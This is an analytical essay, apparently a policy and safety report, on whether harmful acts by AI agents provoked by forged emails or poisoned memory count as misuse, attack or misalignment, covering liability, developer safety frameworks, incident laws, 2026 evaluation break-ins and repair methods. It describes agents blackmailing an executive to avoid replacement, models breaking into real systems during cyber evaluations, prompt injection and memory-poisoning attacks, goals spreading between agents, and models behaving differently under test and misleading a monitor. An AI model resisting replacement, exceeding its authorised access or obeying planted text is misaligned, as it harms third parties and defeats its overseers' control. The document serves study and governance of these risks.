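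But a foreseeable attack can succeed against a careful company, and no court has found that Binance was careless. Liam Salsi, a security specialist quoted by ITPro, found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction. He was criticizing how the company separated its systems, which may have mattered more than the AI tool.

The employees are harder to blame, because one of them thought the job interview was real and the company's security software did not detect the malware. If another company supplied the tool's model, that company's responsibility would depend on whether the attackers exploited a weakness in the model or the permissions Binance had given it, which is unclear from the published accounts. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, both of which are a deployer's responsibility.

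### Would developer liability excuse careless deployers?

If developers had to pay for the harm whenever a forged note provoked a model into misbehaving, deployers might have little reason to be careful. Suppose a company that uses an AI agent could spend $2,000 a year to have an employee approve the agent's riskier emails, preventing an average of $10,000 a year in harm to others. If the developer always pays for that harm, the company saves $2,000 by skipping the approvals. The developer cannot easily fix this, because it doesn't control who can write to the agent or which emails need approval.

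The law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* reports that courts have so far consistently held the deploying organization responsible for harm done by AI systems. This can be unfair. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether a small business with little technical expertise should bear a third party's losses from a prompt injection it could not have foreseen. For example, a small company that bought an email agent could hardly have tested it for blackmail, but the agent's developer could have.

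The best reply to the objection is that the developer and the deployer can both be liable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. Under a negligence rule, the developer would be liable for releasing a model it knew would resort to blackmail, and the deployer for skipping the $2,000 check. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that courts may also consider how carefully a company chose its AI vendor and whether the vendor warned it about foreseeable risks.

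Yao would also assign more responsibility to a user who knowingly switched an agent to autonomous mode, provided the system had offered a meaningful way to review its actions. But that choice would not authorize everything the agent does. Someone who lets an agent "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to let it invent damaging claims about other people, and presumably has not agreed to blackmail either.

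The reply to the worry about deployers' incentives is weaker in the EU. A developer that has compensated a victim can use the directive to recover money from other manufacturers, but not from a company that only used the product. It would have to rely on national law to recover anything from a careless deployer.

Another problem, according to Ramakrishnan, is that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that tests its models for blackmail and publishes the results gives future claimants evidence that it knew of the danger. The words "should have realized" in section 448 give some protection against deliberate ignorance, but a court can apply them only if someone has worked out what a careful developer would have tested. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that government or independent experts should check developers'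 work in advance.

### Paying for harm and deserving blame

Liability determines who pays, and that may not be the party that behaved badly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that for most torts a defendant's intent generally does not decide liability, though it can affect whether a court adds punitive damages. Under the EU's rules, a developer could owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. Such a rule is meant to share the risks of modern technology fairly, not to condemn the manufacturer.

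Binance pledged to cover its customers' losses before anyone had established that it was at fault. The forger in the email story deserves the most blame but may never pay anything. A developer could also deserve blame without owing anything under the EU directive, if it knew that its model would threaten people but the victim suffered only a loss of privacy.

The model's readiness to blackmail can be a defect, like a car's faulty brakes, even if the model isn't guilty of anything. Blaming a model makes sense only if it can be morally responsible, but a court would not need to decide whether it can before ordering its developer to pay.

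The forger's guilt does not excuse a developer that sells a model it knows will blackmail people, or a company that ignores a warning about the model. A developer that looked for the problem and told its customers deserves less blame than one that never checked, even though its honesty may make it easier to sue.

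## Where safety frameworks and incident rules place it

Courts examine a harmful act after it has happened, while developers' safety frameworks are meant to work earlier, by tying certain risks to tests and safeguards before release. Incident laws determine which failures a developer has to report. Most of these rules would not cover the agent that blackmails an executive, mainly because of their thresholds. The frameworks' thresholds are based on a model's dangerous abilities, and those in the American laws on mass casualties or enormous losses, but a threatening email takes little ability and hurts one man. The attacker's role has less effect on whether the rules apply than on which part of a company examines the behavior.

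### Three developers' frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one part on misuse and another on misalignment and AI research. Google defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities" of its models to cause harm. These capabilities are help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and manipulation that could do large-scale harm. When a model reaches a critical level of one of these capabilities, Google has to build and test safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company.

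An outsider who hides an instruction in an email is a threat actor and is arguably using the model, but writing a threat is not a critical capability. The planted-instruction case would count as misuse under this framework only if the outsider instructed the model to do something much more dangerous that it had the skill to carry out, such as attacking a power company. The planted-facts case fits even less well, because a forger who only sends false news is not using the model's capabilities in any ordinary sense.

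The misalignment part begins with a threshold called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". An agent that blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced is trying to undermine human control, so the planted-facts case at least falls under misalignment.

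However, the threshold in Google's framework measures ability. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for the framework's purposes. A model that blackmailed in 96 runs out of 100 but couldn't evade oversight would pass, although Google's other safety practices might catch it. Google periodically assesses models above the threshold. These assessments may consider a model's "alignment propensities", and a high blackmail rate should count against it.

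Google does not explain whether a propensity that appears only when an attacker gives the model false information would count. One example in the misalignment part of its framework suggests that it could, because Google considers whether tests show that safeguards are unlikely to be circumvented by "external threat actors or the model in question". The framework never mentions prompt injection. It recommends processing untrusted inputs in isolated environments, but as one of several measures to stop people from stealing or altering a model.

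In May 2026, OpenAI still described its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divides safeguards mainly into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model.

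The forger is not a user, so the planted-instruction case does not clearly fit that division. The planted-facts case is closer to the safeguards against a misaligned model, but those apply only in narrow circumstances. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment when OpenAI uses models internally, but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers them. An agent that answers mail at another company is not an internal deployment, and it can send a threat without any special hacking skill.

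Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also began mainly with misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted in October 2025 that the policy had so far come into force primarily for "high-stakes human misuse". The policy then required a full argument about a model's misaligned goals only if the model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. The policy reached version 3.4 in July (Anthropic, 2026).

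Anthropic restates its misalignment threat model in the Claude Opus 5 system card. The model concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and the ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Such a system might take "misaligned actions" that make a later global catastrophe much more likely, if something directed it toward that goal "either deliberately or inadvertently".

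The word "deliberately" could cover an attacker. An outsider who planted orders in a model's input would be directing it on purpose, and someone who planted facts might be doing the same if he foresaw how the model would respond. Anthropic may instead have meant a developer or employee who trains a model to do harm. On either reading, the action has to contribute to a global catastrophe, so one blackmail email would not qualify, though it would still be evidence about the model. Anthropic considers this threat model applicable to Opus 5.

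Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a category that fits better. It makes separate arguments about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behavior, unknown misalignment that depends on context, and misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. A readiness to blackmail that appears only after bad news is a natural example of the context-dependent kind, though it becomes known misalignment once Anthropic has seen it in a test. "Engineered" would be the wrong word for the forger's work, because he changed what the model reads, not the model itself.

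Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Attackers increase this risk because they search for such contexts and may find one that testers missed. Anthropic also argues that known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use a model than when Anthropic uses it internally. That is plausible for catastrophes, but strangers can send messages to customers' agents more easily than to internal ones.

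### What system cards report together

System cards have no minimum level of harm for what they report, so they are more likely to cover behavior like the email agent's. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports prompt injection under "agentic safety", together with tests of malicious requests to agents, and gives an overall judgment of misalignment risk separately. The July card for Opus 5 is organized the same way, with a long alignment assessment after the chapter on agents.

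Anthropic's Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as requiring a malicious instruction. The case with the planted instruction therefore belongs under agentic safety, but a forged notice that contains no instruction does not, regardless of how much harm it causes.

The difference affects how thoroughly testers look for the behavior. Anthropic tested planted instructions with 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In coding tasks, it also ran an automated attacker that had improved through practice on earlier models. That attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts when the model used extended thinking, but with 200 attempts per scenario it got through at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. These figures give a company some idea of what a persistent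 attacker can achieve, but every attack contained an instruction, so they don't measure how often an attacker who only plants facts would succeed.

Provoked blackmail would come under the alignment assessment, which covers "undesirable or hidden goals" and has a heading for concerning behavior that the model initiates. Much of this testing is automated. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's main audit tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and the company has added some based on real incidents. The testers invent the facts in these simulations, as the forger does, but usually to learn how the model behaves when events go badly. A model that fails in a simulation of its own replacement would presumably count as misaligned even though every email was fake.

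Anthropic also treats cooperation with human misuse as an alignment matter. It includes "knowing cooperation with misuse" among the behaviors it looks for, and reports that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "misuse robustness" among the alignment measures. So if a user openly asks for a threatening email and the model writes it, the model's alignment results get worse. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, would call the same event misuse and rule out misalignment.

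The word "knowing" partly explains this arrangement. A model that writes a threat for its user can recognize that the user wants to hurt someone, while one that obeys a hidden order may not have detected that an outsider wrote it. But if the order is to threaten an executive, the model can recognize that the act is harmful whoever requests it, so the result could reasonably go in both chapters.

The two chapters can also give different impressions of one model, so a buyer who read only the alignment score could miss a weaker result in the other chapter. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment audit, but in the agentic tests it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Those tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. The model was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so part of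 its low refusal rate may be a trade-off for fewer wrongful refusals.

The same comparison is harder to make for OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT 5.5* that its system cards are much shorter than Anthropic's. His outline of the April 2026 card has a separate section for jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI similarly separates attacks on a model from the model's own conduct.

### The EU code and the international report

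The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The chapter lists misalignment as one way this might happen.

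The code is more helpful on where risks come from, because it treats a model's propensities separately from its capabilities. The propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Blackmail is a clear example of lawlessness, and a developer could record that propensity without first establishing whether the replacement notice was genuine. The code has a separate category for the model's circumstances and other sources of risk, which includes vulnerability to an adversary removing the model's safeguards. That vulnerability is the closest match for planted instructions, though hijacking an agent does not necessarily involve removing its safeguards.

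Developers who follow the code must also report serious incidents, which the AI Act defines fairly broadly. The definition covers any incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because the link can be indirect, an event can still qualify when a forger was involved. The executive could argue that using his private emails to threaten him breached his data protection rights. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this for a single email, but this rule comes closer than any other considered here to covering the ordinary version of the story.

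The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has no legal force, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. An instruction to do harm that an attacker plants would most naturally count as malicious use. Planted facts could count as both malicious use and a malfunction, since the report's definitions of malicious use and misalignment are not mutually exclusive.

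### Incident laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
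- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. It must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as an act without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Blackmail is a form of extortion, so the legislature had conduct like the email agent's in mind, but only when it involves harm on that scale.

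If an outsider planted false facts, the agent would still be acting without meaningful oversight, because the outsider does not supervise it or approve its actions. Planted instructions are a less clear case, because a developer could claim that a human was directing the model. That claim would be strained if the outsider sent one email and never saw what the agent did with it.

The deception clause makes an exception for behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests, and might run fewer of them. A criminal's forged email is not an evaluation, so the clause would still cover a model that deceived its developer after reading one. It does not cover the agent in the story, because that agent threatened a customer's executive and did not deceive its developer.

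The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used different words. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This wording fits the planted-facts case well, because nobody requested the blackmail and the forger was not a user. It would probably also cover a planted order, which comes from someone other than the user, although it is debatable whether a model obeying an order is acting autonomously. The same version listed unauthorized use of a model as a separate kind of incident, which might have covered the order too.

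Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Under California's approach, the developer has to ask what the model did and how much harm followed or became more likely, and it largely doesn't matter who requested the behavior. Adopting this approach avoids arguments over whether a forger is a user, but it also removes the only phrase in either law that directly described unrequested behavior.

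The theft from Binance shows that losses from an attack can exceed $1 billion, and theft is on California's list. Nothing published so far shows that a frontier model carried out the theft. If one had moved the money because the thieves gave it forged facts, the theft would probably still count as a critical safety incident under California's law.

The table shows where the two cases would probably go. It assumes that the harm is one threatening email unless it states otherwise.

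| Rule or practice | Planted-instruction case | Planted-facts case |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Misuse, but only if the order calls for a critical capability | Evidence of misalignment, if the model has reached the stealth threshold |
| OpenAI's framework | Unclear, because the outsider is not a user | Closest to misalignment, but the safeguards mainly concern internal use |
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Possibly a model someone has "deliberately" directed, if a catastrophe could follow | Known or context-dependent misalignment |
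| Anthropic's system cards | Agentic safety, as prompt injection | Alignment assessment |
| EU code of practice | Nearest to vulnerability to adversaries | A harmful propensity, such as lawlessness |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malicious use and malfunction |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable; a catastrophic version probably would be | Not reportable; a catastrophic version would be |
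| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Reportable only with evidence of a greater risk of critical harm | The same, with a better fit to the wording on unrequested behavior |

### The incidents of 2026, with and without an attacker

In several 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into real computer systems although no outsider had provoked them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of these. An evaluation partner had built tests of hacking ability and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

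Anthropic had found three of the incidents by July. It later discovered a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incident of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about accidental break-ins during testing, but the search might miss an agent that blackmailed someone inside a simulated company, because it started from signs of internet access.

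What Claude had been told closely resembles a false justification, except that the evaluators made an honest mistake. By Shah and colleagues' test, the break-ins would be mistakes if the models could not have known that the systems were real, and would be better described as misalignment if the models noticed and carried on. It was reasonable for Anthropic to examine all four as an alignment question, because only examining the models' behavior could show which was the case.

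OpenAI also treated the Hugging Face break-in as partly an alignment problem. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the incident had added urgency to its work on "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards". It was also concerned by early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. That threshold measures a model's capabilities, so it doesn't address the question the incident raised about what a model will do without permission.

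The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. In its report, it used the more neutral phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which does not attribute a motive to the model. The phrase would also fit an agent that someone had provoked, since the company running it had not sanctioned the behavior either. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts of the incident for alignment too.

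Suppose an outsider had planted the same false statement about a simulation, and Claude had then broken into the same systems in the same way. The first public account would probably have described a cyberattack through a manipulated AI model, because investigators would have had a criminal to pursue and an intrusion to stop. If the planted text had also told Claude which server to attack, it would have met Anthropic's definition of prompt injection, and the result would naturally have belonged in the chapter on agentic safety.

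The choice could affect Anthropic's published view of its models. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If an outsider had lied to the models, Anthropic would have had much the same evidence about how they respond to a false assurance. But if its security team had not shared that case, the rating might have stayed at "very low".

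There is one good reason to treat misbehavior provoked by an attacker differently from accidental misbehavior. Compared with an accident, a successful attack is weaker evidence that the behavior will arise by itself and stronger evidence of what an attacker can achieve. Neither difference justifies skipping the alignment assessment.

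## Which repair fits, and what a wrong diagnosis costs

Once a company labels the threatening email, it tends to choose the matching repair. If the label is wrong, the company can spend months on a repair that leaves the cause in place.

### What each repair does

The usual repairs for misuse target customers. A provider checks their identities before giving them access to risky capabilities, scans their requests for signs of abuse and suspends the accounts of those it catches. These measures could stop the user in the requested case, at least after the first attempt, but not an outsider without an account.

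Some misuse safeguards check what the model does regardless of who the customer is, so they can also help with problems other than misuse. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the 2026 break-ins, in which Claude models attacked real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, although no malicious user was involved.

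To repair misalignment, the developer tries to change the model's values by training it on examples or explanations of good conduct, then audits it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes three kinds of audit. The first uses fixed tests to track known failures, but a model may recognize them as tests. The second observes models during training and real use, which covers a wider range of tasks. The third uses AI agents to search for situations that make a model misbehave, much as a forger does.

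OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation. It also found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do the opposite, so an audit can make a model look worse or better than it is.

Better values would help in the planted-facts and natural cases, where the model knowingly chooses blackmail, but not in the fake security drill, where the model is wrong only about the facts.

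Robustness repairs are more varied. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach that Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) summarize in *The Misattribution Gap*. The deployer's standing instructions, the user's requests and text from tools each get a different level of trust, so an order in a stranger's email should carry little weight. Provenance tracking labels each piece of information with its source and limits how the agent may use outside material. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks so that it learns to resist similar ones. Narrow permissions restrict what the agent can do, regardless of its beliefs or goals, for example by requiring a person to approve certain emails.

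An agent that ranks instructions correctly can still believe a false statement. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that decided whether to follow links, each under ten different system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another. Some of the best prompts told models to check whether the sender's address matched the link. When an attacker controlled both the address and the link, phishing detection with these prompts fell by up to half. Litvak then read detailed responses in which models had let such emails through, and the reasoning in 98% of those responses was in line with the misleading signal.

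Litvak calls this failure "informational, not instructional" and suggests giving agents outside sources to consult, such as records of a web domain's age. In the fake drill, the agent likewise needs a reliable way to ask the executive whether he agreed.

The table shows which repairs would probably have stopped the threatening email in each case.

| Case | Banning abusers | Better values | Ranking instructions | Checking claims independently | Human approval of risky emails |
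|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested case | Yes, once caught | Yes | No, the user has authority | No, nothing is false | Only if the approver is not the user |
| Planted-instruction case | No | Yes, because the order is openly harmful | Yes | Yes, if the agent asks its user about the order | Yes |
| Planted-facts case | No | Yes | No, the note gives no order | Yes, if it exposes the forgery | Yes |
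| False-justification case | No | No | Perhaps, if the notice gives an order | Yes | Only if the approver checks with the executive |
| Natural case | No | Yes | No | No, the news is true | Yes |

Human approval could stop the email in all five cases, but only if the approver is honest and isn't fooled by the same forgery as the agent. A company that reviewed every message would also lose much of the benefit of having an agent. The company therefore still needs to know which failure it is dealing with.

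### Blaming the model for a planted document

Ahad and colleagues consider what happens when a company retrains a model but the problem is in its memory. Their test system had three agents that shared a store of documents. One looked up policies, one summarized obligations and one wrote the final report. A false policy document in the store led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules prohibited. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a company finds such violations and retrains the model, but the violations return in the next reporting cycle because the document is still in the store.

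The effect appeared in all five of the fairly small open-weight models tested. For 59 of the 65 documents that worked, the main model's written reasoning cited the document as its authority. In longer trials, the proportion of outputs without a violation fell to about 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was no higher after 20.

This is closer to the false-justification case, though the researchers call it "induced misalignment". If the policy had been genuine, the agents would have been doing their job, although a careful agent might have noticed that a company policy cannot override privacy law. By Shah and colleagues' test, most of these violations look like mistakes, so training the model to have better values would be the wrong repair.

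The researchers then applied three published methods for tracing agent failures to 64 cases in which they knew the document was the cause. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The reported accuracy of these methods on ordinary failures was 53.5%. The 64 out of 64 result comes from the worst of the three methods. The methods were also designed for a somewhat different task, finding which agent in a team caused a failure and when.

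Ahad and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the confusion. Suppose one company has a normal model and a false document in its memory that leads the model to commit a violation. A second company has a clean memory and a model trained to commit the same violation equally often. According to the theorem, the second company could produce any series of session logs that the first produces, so someone who sees only the logs cannot tell which company they came from.

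The proof assumes that the second model matches the first company's violation rate exactly and that nothing in the log distinguishes the false document from harmless text. The second assumption is hard to meet because the logs record what each agent retrieved. An auditor who read the document and knew the privacy rules could see that it called for a violation. The theorem is more convincing if the auditor takes the document for genuine policy or sees only the agents' outputs.

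Ahad and colleagues extend the conclusion to adversarial testing and to analysis of the model's internal activity. This seems to go too far, because their proof compares records of past sessions. An auditor who ran both models with an empty memory would see the violations stop at the first company and continue at the second.

Recording where a document came from can distinguish the two cases, even in the logs. If the system labels the document as supplied by someone outside the company, that label appears in the first company's logs but not in the second's. The researchers' version stores the label with the document and removes certain instructions from outside documents before agents read them. It blocked the attack in 107 of 110 tests. An earlier system lost its labels between sessions in 101 of the 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

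The labels can fail because an agent may summarize an outside document and save the summary as the company's own work, which erases the record of its source. Removing instructions also wouldn't change the forged replacement notice, because the notice contains none, but a label would at least show that it came from outside.

A label also cannot prove that the document caused the violation, since a misaligned model might have an outside document in its memory by coincidence. Ahad and colleagues use a counterfactual test, in which they remove documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerun the system until the violation disappears. The test identified the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios (87.5%). The rate is 84% if a 25th scenario is counted, which they left out because the violation did not recur when they reran it.

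The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%. The researchers also revised their setup over six rounds, in which the detection rate across all 25 scenarios varied between 76% and 84%, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

In the three misses, one model, gpt-oss-20b, kept including patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the planted document. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the system's memory. Neither "attack" nor "model failure" would have been a complete diagnosis in those scenarios.

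A harmful memory entry can come from a misaligned agent as well as from an attacker. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, used a system prompt to give one agent a misaligned goal that it could not yet act on. They then started a second agent with a normal prompt and access to the first agent's notes. The first agent passed the goal on and the second carried it out in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when it described only what that agent cared about.

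An investigator who deleted the note would probably see the second agent behave normally and might conclude that an outsider had planted the note. A provenance record therefore has to identify which person or agent wrote each entry. Checking the notes for suspicious content is not enough either. In one comparison, misaligned goals still spread in 34% of runs with an AI auditor, down from 71%.

### Blaming the attacker for the model's choice

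A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat the incident only as an attack. It traces the threatening email to the forged note, blocks the sender and closes the case. The agent is still ready to blackmail someone over its replacement, so when the IT department really does replace it a year later, the executive may get another threat. Other companies that use the same model face the same risk, and the developer may never learn of the incident.

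Anthropic came close to this mistake with the 2026 break-ins, although the false information came from an error by its testing partner, not from an attacker. The forum post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* quotes Anthropic's first assessment, from July, that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (The harness is the software around the model.) On that view, the main repair was to isolate the test environment properly.

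Anthropic revised this assessment in September after replaying parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely than the original to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

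By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that it was unauthorized. Its failure depended more on a false belief, though Anthropic still considered the behavior reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

Isolating the environment was still necessary, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents. But isolation alone would not have changed the models. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, always after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, had already attributed the incidents to a failure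 of operational security and two alignment problems.

### Training that carries over to new situations

If the diagnosis is a bad disposition, the developer still has to find training that changes it. In Anthropic's experiments for *Teaching Claude why*, examples of good ethical reasoning worked even better in larger amounts. Training on about 85 million tokens (word fragments) of text that resembled the tests reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens.

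More importantly, the advice conversations improved results in a separate automated audit, while training on scenarios like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehavior there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such scenarios.

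A developer that responds to the forged note by training on hundreds of similar notes could get the same result. The model would behave well if the incident were replayed, but a different email might still provoke it into doing something harmful. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Anthropic had more success with material that looked nothing like the test. It trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The quality of the material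 also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice conversations to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

These results suggest that a developer can repair a disposition by teaching principles and reasons. However, they come only from Anthropic's own tests on its smaller models, and the company says it cannot rule out harmful behavior in scenarios it has not tested.

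Some evidence from inside the company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results because they describe the most successful of many attempts.

OpenAI's research gives some reason to hope that a repair can work beyond the cases it was trained on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in fields that the training had not covered. Prompts designed to destabilize the original model also had far less effect on the new one. This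 result is relevant to attacks, but it doesn't show that the model would respond well to a forged replacement notice. Developers should therefore test a repair on provocations unlike both the training material and the original incident.

### Finding the cause by replay

Investigators can combine these methods. They need a copy of everything the agent had read, including its instructions and memory, and an isolated copy of the system to run it in. They then rerun the agent several times, changing one thing each time.

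| Step | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the planted material | The harmful act stops | The material was a necessary trigger |
| | The act continues | The model, the deployer's instructions or other material is enough to cause it |
| Replace it with a true equivalent | The act continues | The same thing could happen with no attacker |
| | The act stops | Something specific to the planted version mattered, such as a hidden order |
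| Ask whether the act would be acceptable if the claims were true | Yes | The agent needs better ways to check claims |
| | No | The agent needs better values, or has obeyed someone it should have ignored |
| Give another model the same material | It behaves well | The first model has a weakness that developers can avoid |
| | It does the same | The weakness is common, or the deception is very hard to detect |

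In the second step, if the investigators only declare the forged note to be true, the agent will behave as before, because nothing it can see has changed. They also have to change the evidence available to the agent, for example by adding a verified sender and a matching entry in the IT department's schedule. In the third step, people make a judgment rather than run an experiment.

The model would probably not resort to blackmail without the forged note, but would probably still do so if the note were genuine. Blackmail would be wrong in either case, and several 2026 models would probably not resort to it. The developer should therefore retrain the model. The company should also verify such notices, because the forger may try something else.

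The fake drill would give the same results in the first two steps, since the agent would also send a mock threat in a genuine drill. Only the third step separates the two cases, and the repair it suggests for the drill is a way to confirm that the executive agreed.

A few replays without blackmail prove little if the agent blackmails only occasionally. An attacker may also have planted several documents, any one of which is enough to provoke blackmail. In that case, removing only one of them would not prevent the blackmail, and testing every combination of ten documents would take 1,024 versions of the replay.

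Investigators should also compare the agent's actions across versions rather than rely on its explanations. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An agent that notices the edits in a replay may also realize it is being tested and behave differently than it did at the company.

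### Could better alignment make misuse easier?

The replay may show that the model needs better alignment, but *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that this repair could increase the risk of misuse. A system aligned in roughly Christiano's sense will work toward malicious goals if the person in control has them. A misaligned system is dangerous in other ways, but a criminal or would-be dictator could not rely on it to carry out a plan.

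The paper argues that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It mainly concerns future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task, though it suggests that a milder version of this tradeoff between alignment and misuse risk may apply to current systems. It also argues that some alignment methods could in principle avoid the tradeoff, and that whether a particular method does so is an empirical question.

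In the email cases, the answer depends on what the training teaches. Training an agent to follow its user more faithfully might help it ignore a stranger's hidden order, but would also make it more useful to a user who wants to threaten someone. Training it to understand why blackmail is wrong should help in both situations, and in the planted-facts and natural cases too. So the objection is strongest against training that teaches obedience. OpenAI's experiment is some evidence that this tradeoff can be avoided, because the retrained model resisted harmful steering and still followed helpful instructions as well as it had before.

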